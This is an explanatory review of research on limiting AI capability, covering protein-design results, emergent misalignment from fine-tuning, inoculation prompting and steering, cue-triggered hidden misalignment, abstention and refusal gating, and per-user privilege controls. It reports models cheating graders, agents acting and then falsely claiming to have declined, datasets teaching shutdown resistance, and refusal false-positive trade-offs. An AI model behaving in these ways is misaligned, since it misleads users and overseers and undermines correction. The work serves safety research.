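A gap in a specialized model's abilities matters less if a general model can do the same work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can design proteins using reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence that the designs bind to five targets. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is a common first step towards a drug, and until recently specialized models did this work.

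In the first experiment, the general model, GPT-6.2, did only part of the design work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. It designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins, and specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, had reported 19%.

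In the second experiment, the GPT-6 models wrote sequences themselves. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. Redesigning part of a protein that already binds is easier than inventing a new one, so these rates are not directly comparable to the 10.9%.

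Hits in the first experiment were also unevenly spread across targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that 18 of the 35 were on a single target, the immune protein IL-17A, while another target had only one. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers choose, and OpenAI's 10.9% and RFdiffusion's 19% do not come from a direct comparison.

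Computer tests allow a closer comparison of general and specialist models. In one test, a model has to design a protein around a fixed structural feature. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and the specialist RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein, GPT-6.2 was right 93% of the time and the specialist DiffDock-L 50%. The general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorized some of the test material. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an account of its own specialist protein model, OpenAI had warned that computer tests in this field are "often of limited value". Binding is also only an early step, because a drug has to be stable, specific and safe as well.

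Anthropic tried a different division of labour in August 2026, which Vonk (2026) describes in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*. Its Claude models designed proteins by choosing, installing and running the specialist tools that protein designers already use. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements had at least one design that bound.

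The targets again differed, so 27% doesn't prove that this arrangement beats either kind of model alone. The arrangement does fit both sides of the old dispute fairly well, because specialist services like those Drexler described did much of the technical work, while an agent like the one Gwern expected selected which of them to use.

### The price of staying narrow

A laboratory with a fixed task and an expert who knows the tools currently seems to lose little by using only specialist models. Specialist models still supplied essential steps in OpenAI's first experiment, and these results do not show that a biologist who used only specialists would have done worse. Someone without that expertise would lose more, because Claude judged which tools to run and a narrow model cannot do that. The loss is also likely to grow as general models improve. On ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's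 stability, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57, and OpenAI's best model on most of its protein tests is unreleased.

OpenAI found that its protein model improved predictably with more data and greater size, so a narrow subject does not by itself stop a model from getting stronger. But a specialized model cannot take on the next task its user thinks of, which makes it easier to control.

A general-purpose model can still undo the protection gained by limiting a specialized one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, the model could reproduce published biological AI tools and run protein-design workflows. This does not mean that it could rebuild something as large as Evo 2, which took an enormous amount of computing to train. But an agent that can operate, and sometimes recreate, specialist tools may also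 be able to help someone adapt them. Leaving dangerous data out of a genome model therefore protects less when the same user has an unrestricted general agent, so developers of general agents need to restrict this work too.

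## Limiting how far fine-tuned behaviour spreads

Fine-tuning a general model for a particular job changes its behaviour as well as its knowledge, and behaviour learned on one kind of task can spread to others. Although the refusals that Yunis and colleagues trained did not spread widely enough, harmful behaviour can spread much too far.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When the researchers then asked about other things, such as how to make a quick buck, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding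 task. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. They suggested that the model generalizes from apparent bad intent, which is absent when the user asks for flawed code as teaching material.

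*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers but not when trained on correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers. Because the reward is only a number, the model could not have copied malice from somebody else's text.

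Their explanation is that the model already has representations of bad characters from pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them. Using a sparse autoencoder, they searched 2.1 million internal features and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful one, which represented a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web text about villains and domination.

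The size of the effect is less certain. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues had also reported that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery they saw disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

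### Asking for the bad behaviour

Fine-tuning examples that show unwanted behaviour often teach something useful as well. For example, a program with a security flaw can also be well documented. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps such examples but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then removes the instruction before release.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

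The likely reason is that the instruction makes the training text less surprising. During training, the push to raise the score of the correct next token is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $z_y$ is the score it gives the token, and $p_y$ is the resulting probability. If the model expects a Spanish word with a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.1, and training has much less reason to change the weights.

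Tan and colleagues then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. An instruction similar in form that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

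In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn useful skills. They trained a version of Qwen 2 with 7 billion weights only on programs that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It had presumably learned the form of a good answer from the examples.

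How well the instruction works depends heavily on its wording. On a mathematics task that taught flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented it better afterwards, so developers can compare instructions before training to choose between them. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

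### Misalignment behind a cue

Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model. Tan and colleagues could still trigger it with other instructions, even "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in several remedies for emergent misalignment. The treated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt shared some feature with the training data.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
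|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | up to 8.7% on single questions |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

Something as slight as a fishing trip could cue the recipe model. The last row also changes how to interpret Betley's original control, because the teaching context had hidden some misalignment that the standard questions did not reveal.

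In one case inoculation made the triggered behaviour worse. The training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. After training with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when roleplaying, it almost never called itself Hitler in nine of ten runs. Putting the instruction back brought the rate close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. A second inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it revived the persona.

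A developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad is unlikely to guess such cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help. It reports that prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when the model's internal representation of them is similar to that of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts their strength better than similar wording does.

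Later versions try to narrow the range of cues. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted behaviour. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary instructions, and inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of model and habit, this stratified version reduced the unwanted behaviour more than plain inoculation did and kept more of the wanted behaviour. The method depends on keeping bad examples out of the clean set, where they substantially increased the unwanted behaviour. Inoculating good examples unnecessarily did little harm.

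Users can still type the inoculation prompt, since it is ordinary English. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the prompt with an invented token. They taught the model what the token meant, used it as the inoculation prompt, then deleted it before release so that no user could enter it. They tested three open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion weights. On their main tasks, models given the English prompt produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after inoculation with the token.

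The token hides the behaviour more thoroughly but does not delete it. An automated prompt search with access to the weights brought back much of it in two of the three models. The method also failed to contain flattery and harassment, and one model lost part of the skill it was supposed to learn.

### Blocking a direction during training

Other methods work on the model's internal calculations. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts by finding directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to an unwanted concept. If $h$ is the representation of a token and $v$ is one such direction, of length 1, the method replaces $h$ during training with

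$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

This removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$. Training cannot reduce the error by strengthening that part, so the model has to fit the data another way. After training, the developer stops removing it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction in this way. When they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model, blocking the direction reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. Blocking a random direction left misalignment at 4.4%, so the choice of direction mattered. When they updated all 32 billion weights of a model, misalignment fell only from 21.4% to 9.8%, evidently because training could still produce much of the same behaviour by another route.

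*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with other methods in nine setups, each meant to teach a model one habit but not another. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between teaching the wanted habit and preventing the unwanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Results varied so much between setups that this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

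### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait during training. The developer collects the model's answers with and without a trait such as malice, and averages its internal representations of each set. The difference is a persona vector:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

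During fine-tuning, the developer adds $\epsilon v$ to the model's representation at one layer, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength, and removes it afterwards.

A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the training data show a trait at level 1, and the model starts at level 0. If the steering vector adds $\epsilon$, training adjusts the model's own level, $m$, until $m + \epsilon = 1$, and the model stays at $m$ when the vector is removed. Without steering, $m$ ends at 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, the vector already supplies the trait, so $m$ stays at 0. With $\epsilon = 2$, $m$ falls to −1 to compensate. Steering away from the trait, with $\epsilon = -1$, raises $m$ to 2. Drake and Eberstadt saw something like this last case when steering a model away from the bad persona during training raised its misalignment from about 24% to about 51%.

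Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared steering with inoculation in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers written in capitals, treating the capitals as a harmless skill that the model should learn. Without protection, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for malice, and 99.4% of its letters were capitals. Steering reduced malice to 37.5 but also reduced capitals to 50.8%. Inoculation reduced malice to 31.5 and capitals to 54.8%. Stronger settings nearly eliminated the malice, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

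Steering was much better than inoculation at reducing malice that a model already had. When the researchers continued training a malicious model on malicious data, steering lowered its malice score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation lowered it by less than one. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt did somewhat better on a less malicious model, but much worse than steering.

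Preventative steering can change behaviour other than the target trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied it to three models while training them to flatter users or to invent facts. Fine-tuning alone had raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, flattery remained at 28% to 76% and invention at 70% to 95%. General knowledge hardly changed, but the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests did. Steering against invention cut the success rate of harmful requests to one model from 72.3% to 4.4%, although that model still invented facts in most answers. Steering against flattery raised the rate for another model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Most of these changes improved safety, but they were unintended, and testing only general knowledge and the target trait would have missed them.

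Riché and colleagues use a removable adapter instead of a vector. They train one adapter to show the unwanted trait, freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. This can work even when no prompt brings the trait out. In one test, all the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher the model did not know. The model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting failed to prevent it from learning the cipher. The plain version of the adapter method left no new cues in the researchers' tests, but it kept less of the wanted habit than inoculation prompting did.

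### Inoculation in production training

Anthropic has used inoculation on its own models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company used a production reinforcement-learning setup to study reward hacking, in which a model cheats the grader to earn a high score. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of this work, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

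Differences in training may partly explain why this success seems to conflict with the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, which they had produced with the inoculation prompt in place and after reasoning in writing. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately, using deliberately false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested Anthropic's models without the inoculation prompt, so their figure does not show what would happen if a user supplied something like it.

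Inoculation lets the model keep cheating during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion weights exploited a loophole on nearly every training problem, but rarely did so once the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. A model that cheats nearly every time probably gets little practice at solving the problem honestly. Riché and colleagues list a shift towards unwanted strategies as a drawback of inoculation in reinforcement learning.

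Gradient routing, which stores unwanted learning in weights that a developer later deletes, can remove the cheating itself. A monitor flags suspicious attempts, and training directs what the model learns from them into those weights. But *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that cheating the monitor misses still earns a high reward and changes the weights that are kept as well as those that are deleted. The method also often does worse on the intended task than penalizing the flagged attempts, possibly because some useful learning is deleted too.

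### Spreading safe conduct

Developers want safe conduct to generalize as widely as possible, which depends on the same process that spreads malicious behaviour from code to medical advice. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, learning to cheat led to broader misalignment, and safety training on chat-like prompts did not generalize far enough to correct it. The training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

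A method that narrows all learning would make the second problem worse. One example is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured on ordinary text. It needs no description of the unwanted trait, because it discourages any change outside the task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that the penalty reduced emergent misalignment but also prevented models from learning tasks very different from what they already did. In Riché and colleagues' comparison, where the wanted habit also had to spread, it performed worst. Applying the same penalty during safety training would presumably limit the spread of honesty as well.

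Inoculation can cause a similar problem by accident. Riché and colleagues cite evidence that training with a fixed prompt can tie any habit to that prompt, even habits the prompt doesn't mention. A company that put the same safety instruction before every example of good conduct might get a model that behaves well mainly when the instruction is present. Stratified inoculation addresses this for the wanted habit by varying the prompts, and safety training could do the same.

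Teaching a model good conduct before fine-tuning does not remove the need to limit how far fine-tuned behaviour spreads. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained on more text about well-behaved AI behaved better than other models at first. After fine-tuning on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, they became about as misaligned as the others.

### Traits nobody predicted

Inoculation, concept ablation and preventative steering can separate harmful habits from useful ones because a developer specifies what to target, with a prompt, a direction or a vector. The developer therefore has to expect a trait in order to target it, which Wichers and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

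The description can sometimes be general. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil" prompt worked even on unpopular tastes in music, which are not obviously malicious. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a secret token appeared in the request. A prompt that described the model as having some unusual behaviour, triggered by an unusual token, greatly reduced the wider misalignment without naming the token or the behaviour. A prompt that mentioned an unusual behaviour but no trigger was much less effective, so the developer still had to suspect the right kind of problem.

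Other methods don't require a description of the trait, but they do require some way to recognize it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) proposes stopping fine-tuning early. Across seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping in time would have kept at least 90% of what the model learned of the task. The developer doesn't need to know why the misalignment arises, but does need a test that detects it, and Dubiński and colleagues' misaligned models passed such tests. In the 2025 comparison of defences, the preferred method was to mix carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, which let models go on learning unusual tasks. Dubiński and colleagues warn that mixing in good data can also leave misalignment that appears only in response to a cue, though they did not test the selection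 of examples used in that comparison.

A developer could instead try to predict the trait from the data, but this is hard for people. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of business-skills data had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for similar cases and collected 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but teach one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

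A developer could therefore ask a model what traits a dataset might teach, and inoculate against the ones it names. Ye and colleagues did not test this combination. Their 86% accuracy also comes from a test where random guessing would be right half the time, whereas a developer with new data has no short list of possible traits to choose from.

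## Allowing each request only part of a model's ability

A developer can keep a model broadly capable but limit how much of its ability each request can use. The simplest controls sit outside the model and either pass a request on or block it. Newer ones switch off part of the model's internal computation, so two people who ask the same question may have access to different amounts of the model's ability.

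### Declining unfamiliar requests

A basic gate checks for requests unlike those the system was built for, and declines them or passes them to a person. *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes such a detector and gives the example of a news summarizer that receives a cooking recipe. The model may produce a confident but wrong summary, but a system with a detector can instead tell the user that no summary is available.

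Most detectors give each request or answer a score, and the operator chooses a threshold below which the system declines. If the system answers a set $A$ of $N$ questions, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its coverage $c$ and risk $r$ are

$$c = \frac{|A|}{N} \qquad r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A} e_i$$

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores help predict which answers are correct, lowers risk too. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why one figure alone can mislead. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer right ones. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of, so a fair comparison of how well the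 models choose what to decline requires equal coverage.

The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns $t$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so the system should answer only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, one wrong answer loses as much, compared with declining, as three right answers gain.

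Engineers of safety-critical machines first declare the conditions in which a machine may operate, such as motorways for a lorry. They call this range the operational design domain. Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that they divide the range into scenarios, work out what could go wrong in each, and design and test the machine until the remaining risk is acceptable. A gate can then keep the machine inside the range. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no declared range except in narrow applications.

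The training data cannot define which requests a model should accept. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that language models learn from such broad text that the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has blurred. A bank's chatbot was almost certainly trained on thousands of recipes, so the bank has to define the range of acceptable requests by the chatbot's job. Dietterich warns that no method can guarantee to detect everything new, so some requests outside that range will get through even if it is clearly defined.

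### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1% are out of scope. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Out of scope | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Answered | 500 | 940,500 |

The system refuses 59,000 requests, and about 84% of those refusals are mistakes. If $b$ is the share of requests that are out of scope, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it flags, the mistaken share of refusals is

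$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}$$

For half the refusals to be correct, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. If 20% of requests were out of scope, only about 17% of the original detector's refusals would be mistakes.

Having a person review flagged requests spares legitimate users a refusal, but at two minutes each, 59,000 reviews would take almost 2,000 hours. The model would still answer the 500 missed requests.

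### Confidence as a signal

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, argues that in some unfamiliar situations a system has no way to work out what to do. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot trained to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is in the way, the robot cannot tell from its training whether breaking the vase matters. Plaut wants such a system to notice that the situation is new and ask for help.

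It can be difficult for a model to notice when it needs help. Plaut and collaborators trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, having learned the wrong goal. They then let the agent hand control to an expert and compared ways of deciding when it should do so. Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Asking whenever the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked better. So did a crude rule that gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, because an agent that has been playing for a long time is probably lost. That rule would be of little use if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

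Language models' probabilities are a somewhat better signal of whether an answer is right. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that chat models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so answers given 90% probability were not right 90% of the time. But right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models. An operator can therefore use the probabilities to rank answers by how likely they are to be right.

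*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models apply the threshold when it is stated in the prompt, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate slightly, by less than one point. The threshold had little effect even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right. In earlier work that Moon cites, four leading models did decline more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they would all have scored higher by declining everything.

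A program outside the model can apply the threshold exactly. Moon had each model estimate whether its own answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and compared them with $t$, so raising $t$ could never raise coverage. But the correction did not carry over well. When calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another at $t = 0.75$, the method did worse than simply adding the "I abstain" line.

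Developers can also train a model to decline. To find out what this adds, Zhang and colleagues split the risk at a given coverage into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and an outside threshold declines 20, of which 16 would have been wrong. That leaves 14 errors in 80 answers, or 17.5%. The formula gives the same result, $0.375 - 0 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.175$.

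Across three models and three sets of factual questions, a leading method of training models to decline had an average $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for the best outside estimator applied to the untrained models. The trained models' remaining advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used an outside threshold to decide when to decline. At equal coverage, their average error rates were 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than those of three methods that train models to decline, and the operator could still adjust the threshold afterwards.

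However, confidence is the wrong signal for enforcing a scope. A model that is good at chemistry will be confident about chemistry questions, even when it is deployed as a bank's chatbot and shouldn't answer them. To identify such questions, the operator needs a detector of subjects or tasks, like the probe that Yunis and colleagues used to restrict a general model to its intended task.

### Agents that should stop

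An agent may find a reason to stop only after it has started work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but one contains a reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent passes only if it completes the task without the problem and, on the other, declines or asks for clarification, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

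The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. Models that were better at finishing tasks were not reliably better at declining the ones they should decline. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, so current scores may be higher, but greater general ability alone would not have raised them.

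When agents should have declined, they carried on without objection in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action without clearly saying so, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed. In the worst failures, 2.6% of runs, an agent acted and then claimed to have declined. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

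A gate that checks only the opening request would miss many of these cases, because in 97 of the pairs the reason to stop appeared only after the agent used its tools. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already seen the reason and continued anyway. An operator could put a second gate in front of actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. When one agent works for another, *EARS* (2026) adds that a useful signal to stop must include the reason and what the coordinating agent can do next.

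Telling models when to quit a task may make them safer with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and added a prompt telling them to quit in specified situations, for example if they could not rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment did not include a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain all of the improvement.

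### Reducing privilege inside the model

Outer gates leave the whole model available to every request they let through. An operator could tell the model to act less able for some users, but *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) found that ordinary prompting does not reliably stop models given a role at a certain school level from showing abilities above it. A gate inside the model changes the model's computation instead of relying on a prompt.

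In *No More, No Less*, Paulius Rauba and colleagues define a request's privilege as the internal computation it can reach. They divide control into three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its text or the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level. An enforcer applies that level inside the model.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are grids of weights. The researchers replace a matrix $W$ with the product of two others, $B$ and $A$, and use only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

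$$W(g) = B_g A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i\, a_i$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i$ is a row of $A$. The rank is the number of pairs in use, and each extra pair lets the layer produce one more independent pattern. Each level keeps everything the layer can compute at lower levels, so the operator can raise or lower privilege without changing the stored weights.

Lowering the rank of an ordinary model's matrices in this way ruins the model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it first, using both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank at every training step. The model then got worse only gradually as the rank fell.

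The allocator, $\phi$, should grant as little privilege as the work allows. If $r(x,y)$ scores answer $y$ to request $x$, and $u_0$ is the lowest acceptable average score, the aim is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \ge u_0$$

The researchers tested five allocators on simple artificial tasks. The table shows accuracy and average rank, averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, for a Qwen model with half a billion weights and a maximum rank of 896.

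| Allocator | Finding a string in a longer one | Comparing the lengths of two strings |
|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 100%, rank 896 | 99%, rank 896 |
| Always lowest rank | 78%, rank 56 | 71%, rank 56 |
| One fixed rank, chosen in advance | 93%, rank 299 | 92%, rank 485 |
| Start low, rise step by step if unsure | 90%, rank 178 | 90%, rank 223 |
| Start low, jump to full rank if unsure | 90%, rank 353 | 90%, rank 385 |

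Raising the rank step by step used 40% to 54% less rank than the best fixed level. It was also two or three points less accurate, which may account for some of the saving, and it had to run the model several times on hard questions. A Llama model with about a billion weights didn't need a sophisticated allocator, because it scored at least 96% on every task at its lowest rank.

These allocators give the most privilege to the requests that are hardest for the model. This is a problem for security because a request for help with a weapon may well be hard. A safe allocator would also need to limit privilege based on who is asking.

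Lowering the rank everywhere weakens the model in general, and its performance on the hardest problems drops first. To target a subject, the researchers lowered the rank only in selected parts of the network. They searched for combinations that reduced the Qwen model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, and penalized any drop of more than one point in other subjects. They report finding several that left the other subjects intact.

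They also checked whether low rank removes information or only hides it. They told a model with a billion weights to ignore questions about brackets and write a poem about the moon instead. At high rank, its answers fell to about chance, but a probe could still read the right answers from its internal activity. At low rank, the probe failed too, so the information was gone for that request, although the full weights still held it.

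### Separate settings for each user

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) extend this method to many users of one model. They let each of 84 matrices in Qwen3-1.7B be set to one of ten levels. Each user has a profile of 84 settings, which the system applies after identifying the user. A vetted virologist might get every matrix at its full level, while an anonymous visitor gets a profile that weakens the model's ability in biology. Because there are $10^{84}$ possible profiles, the researchers test the matrices one at a time and then search for good combinations of the promising ones.

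Users may be subject to several restrictions, and they may also help one another. If $c(k)$ and $c'(k)$ are two profiles' settings for dial $k$, then

$$\text{both restrictions: } \min\{c(k),\,c'(k)\} \qquad \text{pooled access: } \max\{c(k),\,c'(k)\}$$

If one profile sets three dials to (3, 10, 10) and another sets them to (10, 4, 10), a user under both restrictions gets (3, 4, 10). Two users who share answers can use whichever answer is better, so the operator should plan as if they had (10, 10, 10), the whole model. In the experiments, several pairs of profiles lowered different dials, so taking the higher setting on each dial gave full privilege. Profiles that are safe for two users separately may therefore be unsafe when those users share answers.

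Adding restrictions should never make a forbidden subject more accessible. Vanagas and colleagues prove that it does not, provided that turning a dial down never raises accuracy. That assumption does not always hold, since accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. But on questions the search had not used, combining restrictions lost at most 2.4 points of the suppression that one of them achieved alone, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. On average, combinations suppressed the target subjects more than single restrictions did.

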